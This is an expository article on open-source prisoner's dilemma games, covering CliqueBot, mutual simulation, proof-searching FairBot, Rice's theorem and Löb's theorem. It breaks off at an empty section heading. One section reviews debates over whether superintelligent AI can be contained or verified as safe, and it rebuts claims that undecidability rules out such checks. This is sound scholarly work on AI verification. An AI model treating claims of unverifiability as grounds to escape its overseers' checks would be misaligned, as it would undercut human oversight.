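# Mutual source-code verification and Löbian cooperation in open-source games

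## What changes in a prisoner's dilemma when each player can read the other's code?

An open-source game is a game whose players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before choosing an action. People write the programs and collect the payoffs, but they make no decisions after submitting the code. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly using the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which textbook game theory predicts that both players will betray each other. Programs that can read each other's code sometimes do better. For example, two programs can cooperate because each has found a proof that the other will. Researchers call this Löbian cooperation, after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem guarantees that the proofs exist.

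Hardly any real agents disclose their complete source code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, treats full disclosure as the limiting case of the normal situation, in which agents who deal with one another have some information about each other. This limiting case is useful for studying whether disclosure can create trust. If distrust survives full access to the code, it must come from the payoffs or from the difficulty of working out what the code will do, since no information about the program is missing.

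### Why both players defect

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story and the name. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Staying silent is the "cooperative" move and confessing is "defection".

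The payoffs below are the ones that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one unit more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Row can work this out from his own payoffs, without knowing anything about Column. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

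Weaker arguments also favor defection. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing his own strategy alone. Defection also guarantees at least 1, while a cooperator may get nothing. Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, provided they are uncertain how many rounds remain, because a player can then punish a defection in a later round, which is impossible in a single-round game.

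People have nevertheless argued for cooperating in the single round. Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that Row might reason as follows. Column is as rational as I am and faces the same problem, so he will make the same choice. We will get 2 each if we both cooperate and 1 each if we both defect, so I should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in 1983 and called this reasoning "superrationality". The usual reply is that Row's choice does not affect Column's, because Column is in another cell, and Row gains a unit by defecting whatever Column has decided. Philosophers have refined both positions, and each still has defenders.

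Howard set that dispute aside and replaced the two people with two computer programs. He assumed that the players can read each other's code, rather than that they know each other to be rational. Anyone can then check whether the players are "similar" by comparing the two texts.

### Programs in place of players

This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can take as input, a fact that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces to John von Neumann. Let X and Y be two programs, and let X(Y) be the action that X outputs when given the source code of Y. When the two meet, X plays X(Y), Y plays Y(X), and the table above gives the payoffs.

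The designers who submit the programs are playing a larger game, in which each strategy is a program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by submitting a different one. If U₁ and U₂ are the designers' payoffs, the pair (X, Y) is a program equilibrium when U₁(X, Y) ≥ U₁(X′, Y) for every program X′ and U₂(X, Y) ≥ U₂(X, Y′) for every program Y′.

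The definition needs every program to produce an action, but a program can run forever. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a small language without loops, so every program halts, and by assigning a very bad payoff to faulty code. Howard imposes a time limit. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action that takes effect if the machine never halts or gives invalid output. He says the choice of default is arbitrary, and that needing one shows that the ordinary description of a game leaves out the deliberation before a move.

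The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and if designers could submit only these two, they would be back in the original dilemma. The dominance argument for defecting holds the opponent's action fixed while Row switches from cooperating to defecting, so it fails once a program's action can depend on what it reads. For any given output of the other program, outputting "defect" still raises Row's payoff by one unit. But Row's designer chooses a text that the other program takes as input, so when she replaces X with X′, the opponent's action Y(X′) may differ from Y(X).

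No program dominates any other. Take two programs X and X′ whose texts differ at all. An opponent can store a copy of X, defect if it meets X, and cooperate with everything else. Against that opponent, X earns at most 1 and X′ earns at least 2. This holds even when X is DefectBot, so which program is best depends on the programs it will meet.

Superrationality links the two players' choices through shared reasoning, so critics could complain that Row was treating a correlation as an influence. In the open-source game, Row's code is an input to Column's program, so it influences Column's choice as any input influences an output.

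### CliqueBot

One strategy is for a program to cooperate if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and to defect otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, which is now the usual name.

If both designers submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits any other program, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The designer who switched then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. Since neither designer can gain by switching to another program, two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, and they cooperate in a game played once.

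Here is what each of the simple programs earns against the others. The figure is the payoff to the program named at the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A pair of DefectBots is also a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Open source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing mutual defection. The cooperative equilibrium is more stable, because switching from CliqueBot to another program against CliqueBot always lowers the designer's payoff, while switching from DefectBot to CliqueBot against DefectBot leaves it unchanged.

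Howard illustrates the difference with a tournament of ten programs, five that always defect and five copies of MIRROR, where each program plays every other once. A defector earns 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program earns 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. He adds that in a population made up entirely of MIRROR programs, a small group of invaders would do badly and die out over a few generations.

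CliqueBot is also unexploitable, a property that matters for every program discussed from here on. A program X is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects on it; formally, there is no Y with X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, where C stands for cooperation and D for defection. CliqueBot meets this definition because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. CooperateBot does not, because it cooperates with DefectBot. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. Unexploitability protects a designer from the payoff of 0 but does not guarantee more than 1.

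Howard anticipated the objection that two copies of one program are really a single player and so never face a dilemma. A program could compare only the subroutine that its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so the two programs might differ in everything else they do. One could even write programs P and Q that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. The payoffs also count against the objection. If the two players shared their interests, the table would show each of them receiving the sum of both payoffs, and there would be no dilemma.

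Several authors found this program independently. Howard took the idea of players who can read one another from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying games in which players have numerical codes for their programs written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Just before his article went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Rubinstein covered the construction in a 1998 textbook and extended it beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004, coined the term "program equilibrium", and proved a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs such equilibria can support.

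### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's code with its own, but the description so far omits how it gets its own. It cannot store a complete copy inside itself, because the program would contain both the copy and the instructions that use it, making it longer than the copy.

Tennenholtz gets around this by fiat. His language has variables that hold the text of every player's program, one's own included. No such help is necessary, though, and Howard shows why with an algorithm in plain English. Let A be a block of instructions, and let the whole program be A followed by a second copy of A in quotation marks. The instructions in A tell the program to do two things:

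1. Check that the opponent's code begins with the text that stands in quotation marks at the end of this program.
2. Check that the rest of the opponent's code is that same text again, in quotation marks.

If both checks succeed, the opponent's code is A followed by A in quotation marks, which is identical to the program doing the checking. The stored text is only about half of the program, but it is enough because the program uses it twice, once to check the opponent's instructions and once to check the quotation.

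Howard also wrote this out in BASIC. His 37-line program consists of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a line that marks the end. On its first pass through the stored data, the program compares each line with the opponent's instructions. On the second, it puts the word DATA in front of each line and compares the result with the opponent's data. At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

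Programmers call the technique quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and it has many uses beyond self-recognition. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, states that one can always write a program as though it had access to its own source code. The diagonal lemma is the analogous result for formulas of arithmetic. One can therefore write a program defined as "cooperate if the opponent cooperates with this program" even though the definition refers to itself, but this doesn't guarantee that the program will ever reach an answer.

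### Why one added comment ends the cooperation

Suppose one of the two designers adds a comment to her copy of CliqueBot, which doesn't affect how the program runs. The modified program still recognises exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. When it meets the original, both programs find a mismatch and defect. Each designer gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate and their code showed it. Howard, who saw the problem at once, gives the example of a few extra spaces in one line of the BASIC program, with the matching change to the stored data. He describes the result as a population whose members cooperate within their type but not across types, although the differences between types are minute.

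Howard and McAfee each invented a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire and colleagues observe.

A more careful comparison would not solve this problem. A designer can have her program ignore comments and spaces, compare only the relevant subroutine, as Howard proposed, or accept a list of other programs that would accept hers in return. These measures let her program cooperate with more opponents, but only with variations she thought of in advance. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting cooperation brittle, and they also object that the reasoning about whom to trust is done outside the program, by people who agreed beforehand on what to submit. Reading the opponent's code only confirms that the agreement holds, so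 CliqueBot does not help two strangers who exchange code without a prior agreement.

A designer cares about how the opponent will act. The exact text of the opponent's code is at best a clue to that, because infinitely many different programs can behave the same way.

### Why running the opponent's code does not help

If the opponent's action is what matters, the natural approach is to simulate the opponent. A program X could run the opponent's code with X's own code as input, then copy the resulting action. X cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and comments in the code don't affect its choice.

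When X plays against a copy of itself, it must run the copy on X's code to choose an action. The copy begins by running X on the copy's code, which begins by running the copy again, and so on. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it to return an answer, and there is no innermost simulation, so X never chooses an action, however fast the computer is.

The rule "Do what the other player does" does not determine an action when both players follow it, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. If one player imitates while the other does the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Rubinstein makes this point by comparing reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not yet an algorithm, but "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" is one, and CliqueBot carries it out.

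A time limit stops the endless nested simulation but does not produce cooperation. Howard considers a program that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, copies the opponent's action if the simulation finishes, and defects otherwise. Two such programs with the same N both run out of time and defect, because each would have to simulate an opponent that itself spends N steps on simulation before doing anything else. Giving one of them a much larger N does not help. The program with the smaller limit still runs out of time and defects, and the other correctly predicts the defection and copies it.

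The program with the larger limit can do well against opponents of another sort. A slower program that recognises it, from a stored listing of its code, gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so should cooperate. Howard points out that this gives rise to a hierarchy in which every program has some other program above it that can forecast its moves, with none at the top. (There is a way to make mutual simulation halt and end in cooperation, by having each program occasionally cooperate without looking, but it dates from much later.)

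### Reasoning about code instead of running it

A person can predict what a program will do without running it. If every path through the code ends in an instruction to defect, a short proof shows that the program defects against every opponent. The proof stays just as short even if the opponent's code would take a million years to run. A program can also search for such proofs, as long as "proof" is defined precisely enough for a machine to check one. Logicians developed such a definition in the first half of the twentieth century, and Löbian cooperation relies on a few of their ideas.

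A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and a computer can check it line by line. For example, if S means "the next number after", then S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. The axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

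Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. It has axioms for "next number", addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. This lets PA prove that 0 + n = n for every n, which checking individual cases could never establish.

Statements in PA are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found that they can also describe texts if one codes the texts as numbers. For example, if the symbol "0" has the code 1 and the symbol "=" has the code 2, then the statement "0 = 0" has the symbol codes 1, 2, 1. One can pack these into the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90 and recover the text by factoring. Source code is text, so programs have such numbers too, and the claim that X outputs C when its input is Y becomes a statement of arithmetic. PA can prove statements of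 this sort, such as that CooperateBot(Y) = C for every Y.

Proofs are also texts, so PA can express claims about what PA proves. Here □A stands for the arithmetical statement that A has a proof in PA. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is the true statement that 1 + 1 = 2 has a proof in PA. If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, because it can verify the proof by calculation. Showing that A has no proof is much harder, since there are infinitely many candidates to rule out.

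A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Logicians write ¬ for "not" and ⊥ for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that PA cannot prove this statement unless PA is inconsistent.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, because a sound system proves only true statements. For example, if we add to PA the false axiom □⊥, which asserts that PA is inconsistent, the resulting system is still consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but it is not sound. A program that acts on a proof relies on the soundness of its formal system. FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, cannot be exploited if its system is sound, but an unsound system might lead it to cooperate with a defector.

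Finally, one can strengthen PA by adding the axiom that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. This gives PA+1, PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up through PA+n. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the difference with DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against every X. It does not prove that it has no proof of DefectBot(X) = C, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can rule out PA's inconsistency, so it proves ¬□(DefectBot(X) = C). Similarly, FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but a program must reason in PA+1 rather than PA to prove that FairBot defects.

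## How can one program verify another when the halting problem is undecidable?

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed this independently in 1936. Almost any question about what programs do is also undecidable, including whether they cooperate. FairBot can still verify many opponents by searching for proofs about their code, because it does not need an answer for all of them.

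### A program that defeats any perfect predictor

Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect predictor of cooperation. The predictor P takes the code of two programs, Y and X, always halts, and correctly outputs the action Y(X). One can then write a contrarian program K, which does the following when it receives the code of an opponent X:

1. Run P on K's own code and the code of X.
2. Defect if P outputs C, and cooperate if P outputs D.

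K gets its own code by quining. If P predicts that K will cooperate with X, K defects, and if P predicts that K will defect, K cooperates. P is therefore wrong about K against every opponent, so no perfect predictor exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of taking any list of real numbers and constructing one that is missing from it by changing the digits along the list's diagonal. Replacing "cooperate" with "halt" and "defect" with "run forever" gives the usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

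K consists of P and a few extra lines. Disclosure makes K easier to write, because any program that relies on P must disclose P's code as part of its own. P still fails even if it only has to predict opponents that halt, because K halts whenever P does. P could run Y on X and report the result, which would never be wrong, but then P and K would simulate each other endlessly and P would never halt.

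### Rice's theorem

The halting problem also rules out a perfect predictor. Suppose the game counts a program that never halts as defecting. For any program T and input I, let Y be the program that runs T on I, discards the result and then cooperates. Y cooperates if T halts on I; otherwise Y never halts and counts as defecting. A program that could always predict whether Y cooperates could therefore solve the halting problem.

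Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral thesis. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, however the program is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. To prove the theorem, we can assume that programs that run forever on every input lack the property, since otherwise we can use its opposite. Given a program Q that has the property, we can write a program that first runs T on I and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when T halts on I, so a method for deciding the property would again solve the halting problem.

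The theorem does not limit CliqueBot because CliqueBot only compares texts, and an algorithm can always decide whether two texts are identical. The theorem applies once a program tries to judge its opponent by behaviour. The LessWrong forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* concludes that one agent cannot reliably establish any interesting property of another from its source code, even if the two are clones. If that were right, reading an opponent's source code would be of little use beyond comparisons like CliqueBot's.

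### Acting on a proof and defaulting otherwise

No method works for all programs, but the post conflates this with two claims that don't follow from it: that particular programs are hard to verify, and that a designer must use whatever code she happens to have. As one reply to the post observes, a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts. A designer can also write her program so that others can verify it. Another reply gives the example of Coq and Idris, programming languages whose type systems ensure that every program they accept will halt. They also reject some programs that would have halted, which the programmer must then rewrite.

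A verifier needs only a one-sided test, which can confirm that an opponent cooperates but may be unable to confirm that it doesn't. FairBot uses such a test. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects if it finds none. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because FairBot does not have to distinguish opponents that defect from those whose cooperation it cannot prove.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which properties allow one-sided tests. A test can confirm a property only if a finite record of the program's behaviour is enough to establish it. If a program must never take a forbidden action, running it will eventually reveal any violation, but no method can confirm every program that complies. If a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every program that complies, and no method can confirm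 every program that doesn't.

Verification is easier in a one-shot game because the verifier only needs to predict the opponent's action on one input, the verifier's own code. If the opponent cooperates, it does so after finitely many steps. Determining whether an opponent would cooperate with everyone is much harder, like determining whether a program answers every request, though such proofs exist for particular programs such as CooperateBot.

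An unlimited search for a proof may never end, so a practical verifier needs a proof budget, which is a maximum length for the proofs it searches. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives Python code for such a search. The code goes through every string of at most k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. There are finitely many such strings, so the search always halts, although it may take an enormous amount of time. FairBot with this limit is called bounded FairBot, which Critch and colleagues call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

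They also define the mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If CUPOD can only search proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

The default action therefore determines which mistakes a program can make. If its formal system is sound, bounded FairBot never cooperates with a defector, though it may defect on a cooperator. CUPOD never defects on a cooperator, but a defector can exploit it if the proof of defection is too long.

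### Cooperators that a verifier turns away

To stay safe, bounded FairBot must defect against some opponents that cooperate with it, as a version of the contrarian program shows. Let F be bounded FairBot with budget k. Let K run the same search as F, for a proof of at most k symbols that K cooperates with F. K defects if the search succeeds and cooperates if it fails. If the search succeeded, F's formal system would prove that K cooperates when K in fact defects. A sound system cannot prove a falsehood, so the search fails, K cooperates and F defects.

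K's cooperation has a proof, since one can write down every step of the failed search, but that proof is longer than k symbols. A larger budget would let F recognise this K, but another contrarian exists for that budget.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same construction for halting. Their verifier may abstain but must never be wrong. They write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and otherwise stops at once. The verifier has to abstain, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the verifier is never wrong can prove this in a few lines.

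The programs that a verifier misses need not be much larger than the verifier. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound n-bit set of rules leaves out some compliant program of about n bits, since a program can contain the rules and a fixed amount of extra code for doing the opposite. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a related limit: no fixed formal verifier can certify all the sufficiently complex cases that comply with a policy, where a case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

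Sometimes no proof of any length shows what an agent will do. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent whose action depends on whether PA+ω, the system that combines the axioms of every PA+n, is consistent. Suppose the agent cooperates if PA+ω is consistent and defects otherwise. PA+ω is consistent, so the agent cooperates with everyone. But no PA+n can prove that PA+ω is consistent, because that would imply its own consistency, which it cannot prove. No PA+n can disprove it either, because it is true and these systems are sound. FairBot therefore defects against an agent that always cooperates, and would still do so if it searched for proofs in PA+1 or PA+1000.

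This example depends on Barasz and colleagues defining agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not any computation settles them. A program could search for a contradiction in PA+ω and defect if it found one, but it would search forever, and it would count as a cooperator only if the rules made cooperation the default for programs that never halt. If an opponent halts and outputs C, a step-by-step record of its run can always be turned into a PA proof that it outputs C, so the only obstacle with such opponents is the length of the proof. Barasz and colleagues note that the agents they are interested in have finite versions that always return an answer.

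Whether a refusal hurts a program's designer depends on the opponent. When F defects on K, F's designer gets 3 and K's designer gets 0, so F's designer loses nothing by failing to recognise a program that would have cooperated anyway. A designer does lose when the opponent's cooperation depends on a similar test. For example, two copies of bounded FairBot with budgets of 10 characters both fail to find a proof and defect, so each designer gets 1 instead of 2.

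A cooperative program does better if other programs can recognise that it will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible if a verifier can prove it within its proof budget, and they point out that bounded FairBot cooperates only when it can find such a proof. It defects against programs whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyse, even if they would cooperate. A designer can write simpler code or supply a proof with it, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

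### Does undecidability make advanced AI unverifiable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) draw a much broader conclusion from the same theorems. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they argue that no algorithm can determine whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. They consider a machine that runs a program T on an input I and then does something harmful. It causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so a general test for harm would solve the halting problem.

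This proves that no test works for every program, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable. They reach their conclusion about superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. The conclusion does follow for a machine that carries out whatever program it receives, including the harmful operation, since no algorithm can sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

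The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, which does not prevent anyone from proving Pythagoras's theorem. It also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, because engineers could build a highly capable system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

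A machine can run arbitrary programs without letting them determine what it does. For example, a program could run any code it receives for a million steps, ignore the result and cooperate. It is easy to prove that this program cooperates, even though no general method can predict what the received code would do if it ran longer. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore needs the stronger assumption that arbitrary programs can control the machine's harmful actions. They argue that the machine must be general because restricted programs could not solve problems such as epidemics and climate change, but this does not show that the programs it runs can control its harmful actions.

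They also conclude that any practical test must accept some positive rate of error, but this is true only of a test that has to classify every machine. A sound one-sided test never approves a harmful machine, though it will refuse some harmless ones.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system which is never wrong, and which people trust never to be wrong, cannot reason at a human level. By their strict definition, a system falls short if there is even one problem that a person can provably solve and the system never can. In their proof, the system is a verifier, and the people assume that it is never wrong, a premise the verifier itself does not use. Another program that started from this premise could also solve the problem that the verifier cannot, so the theorem does not separate people from machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does.

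In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can check its output on all 2^L inputs. But even 100 bits allow about 10^30 inputs, and Melo and colleagues concede that a decidable question may still be intractable. They also describe how to build an unlimited number of verified systems by combining components already proved safe.

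Verification can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number t, run T for t steps, and output D if T has halted by then and C otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs D requires deciding whether T halts. Checking every case works for the neural network because it has finitely many inputs and a limited running time.

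In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that the problem remains even if we consider only finite machines. He agrees that exhaustive search can verify any single finite system, though it may be intractable. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee for AI would have to cover every finite structure, because a system that modifies itself might take on any configuration.

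He also proves, using Rice's theorem, that under certain conditions no algorithm can decide for every system whether its safety will survive the next self-modification. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow, because a theorem about all systems does not rule out a proof about one of them. Suppose version t of a program outputs 2(n + t) on input n. Every version computes a different function, but a short proof by induction shows that they all output only even numbers.

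Time limits are a more important difficulty for open-source games. If a rule concerns only the first T steps of a program's run, a verifier can always check it by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs. If it were always much faster, a program could run the verifier on itself within the limit and then do the opposite of what it predicted. An outside verifier can take more time than the programs it checks, but two players with the same time limit, such as Howard's time-limited simulators, have no such advantage over each other. Their cooperation therefore has to rest on proofs much shorter than the computations they describe.

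## Why do two agents that each wait for a proof end up cooperating?

FairBot cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot's action by whether a proof exists, however long it would take to find. In the matches below, Bounded FairBot behaves the same way if its proof budget is large enough.

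### What most people predict

Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two bounded FairBots with a large budget would do against each other. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had tried the question without hints in his presence, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. These are a speaker's recollections, not a survey, but the answers are one-sided enough to be informative.

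Most people in the audiences gave the same reason. The first FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the second will, and the second cooperates only if it proves that the first will. They reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever. No finite proof can contain an infinite chain, so neither program would find a proof. Critch describes the same intuition in terms of timing, saying that neither program has a line of code telling it to take a "leap of faith", so it seems that neither can be the first to cooperate.

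Both outcomes look consistent. If the programs find a proof that they cooperate, they cooperate, and the proof was right. If they find no proof, they defect, and there was no cooperation to prove. But bounded FairBot is deterministic and always halts, so only one of these outcomes can happen. People who notice this usually conclude that if no short argument shows which one, the search must fail and the programs must defect.

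The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission.

### Löb's theorem

The result comes from a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a statement equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a suitable formal system can neither prove nor refute it. Henkin asked about a statement equivalent to its own provability (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*). "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a statement, because FairBot cooperates with its copy exactly when PA proves that it does.

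Löb answered in 1955 that such statements are always provable. His theorem needs only one direction of the equivalence. Writing → for "if … then", it states that for any statement P:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

This is surprising because □P → P looks too weak to prove anything. It states only that P is true if PA proves it, which holds for every P if PA is sound. But Löb's theorem is about which of these statements PA itself can prove, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns against confusing this with what we believe about PA from outside. If PA could prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A sound system therefore cannot prove □P → P when P is false, even though □P → P is true. If P is ⊥, then □P → P means that PA is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

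Löb's theorem thus limits which statements PA can prove to be true if provable. It leads to cooperation because PA can prove □P → P from the way the programs are written, without assuming that its own proofs are sound. If P states that two programs will cooperate, and both are written to cooperate when they find a proof of P, then a proof of P makes P true.

The proof of the theorem uses three rules about provability, along with ordinary logic:

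- **Necessitation:** if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one can join them into a proof of B.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but as a statement that PA itself can prove.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which gives a statement Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". In the proof below, ↔ means "if and only if".

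| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)) | Necessitation, from one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □Ψ → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □Ψ → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
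| 9 | Ψ | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □Ψ | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any P and show that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of P. The assumption lets us infer P from "P is provable", which gives line 8. Line 8 is what Ψ states, so PA has proved Ψ, and P follows.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then P" and seems to prove any P. Ψ avoids the paradox because it involves provability instead of truth. Getting from □P to P requires an extra assumption, which PA can prove only for some statements P.

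### Two FairBots written by strangers

For two identical FairBots, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove □P → P from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

Barasz and colleagues regard it as an accident that the two programs are the same here, and they give a second derivation for two separate implementations. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Writing ∧ for "and", PA can prove each of these in turn:

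1. □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves B, the first FairBot finds a proof of B and cooperates. Since PA proves A, the second FairBot does the same.

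This derivation uses only two facts about the programs, the implications in line 1, so the designers don't have to agree on a text beforehand. One could write her FairBot in BASIC and the other could write his as a formula, as Howard and McAfee did with their versions of CliqueBot, and the programs would still cooperate.

The two programs do not have to use the same formal system. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that some system can carry out the derivation and that both programs' systems prove everything it proves. For example, one FairBot could search for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both prove everything PA proves, so the programs cooperate.

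Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved the result for bounded FairBot in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

### Where the regress argument goes wrong

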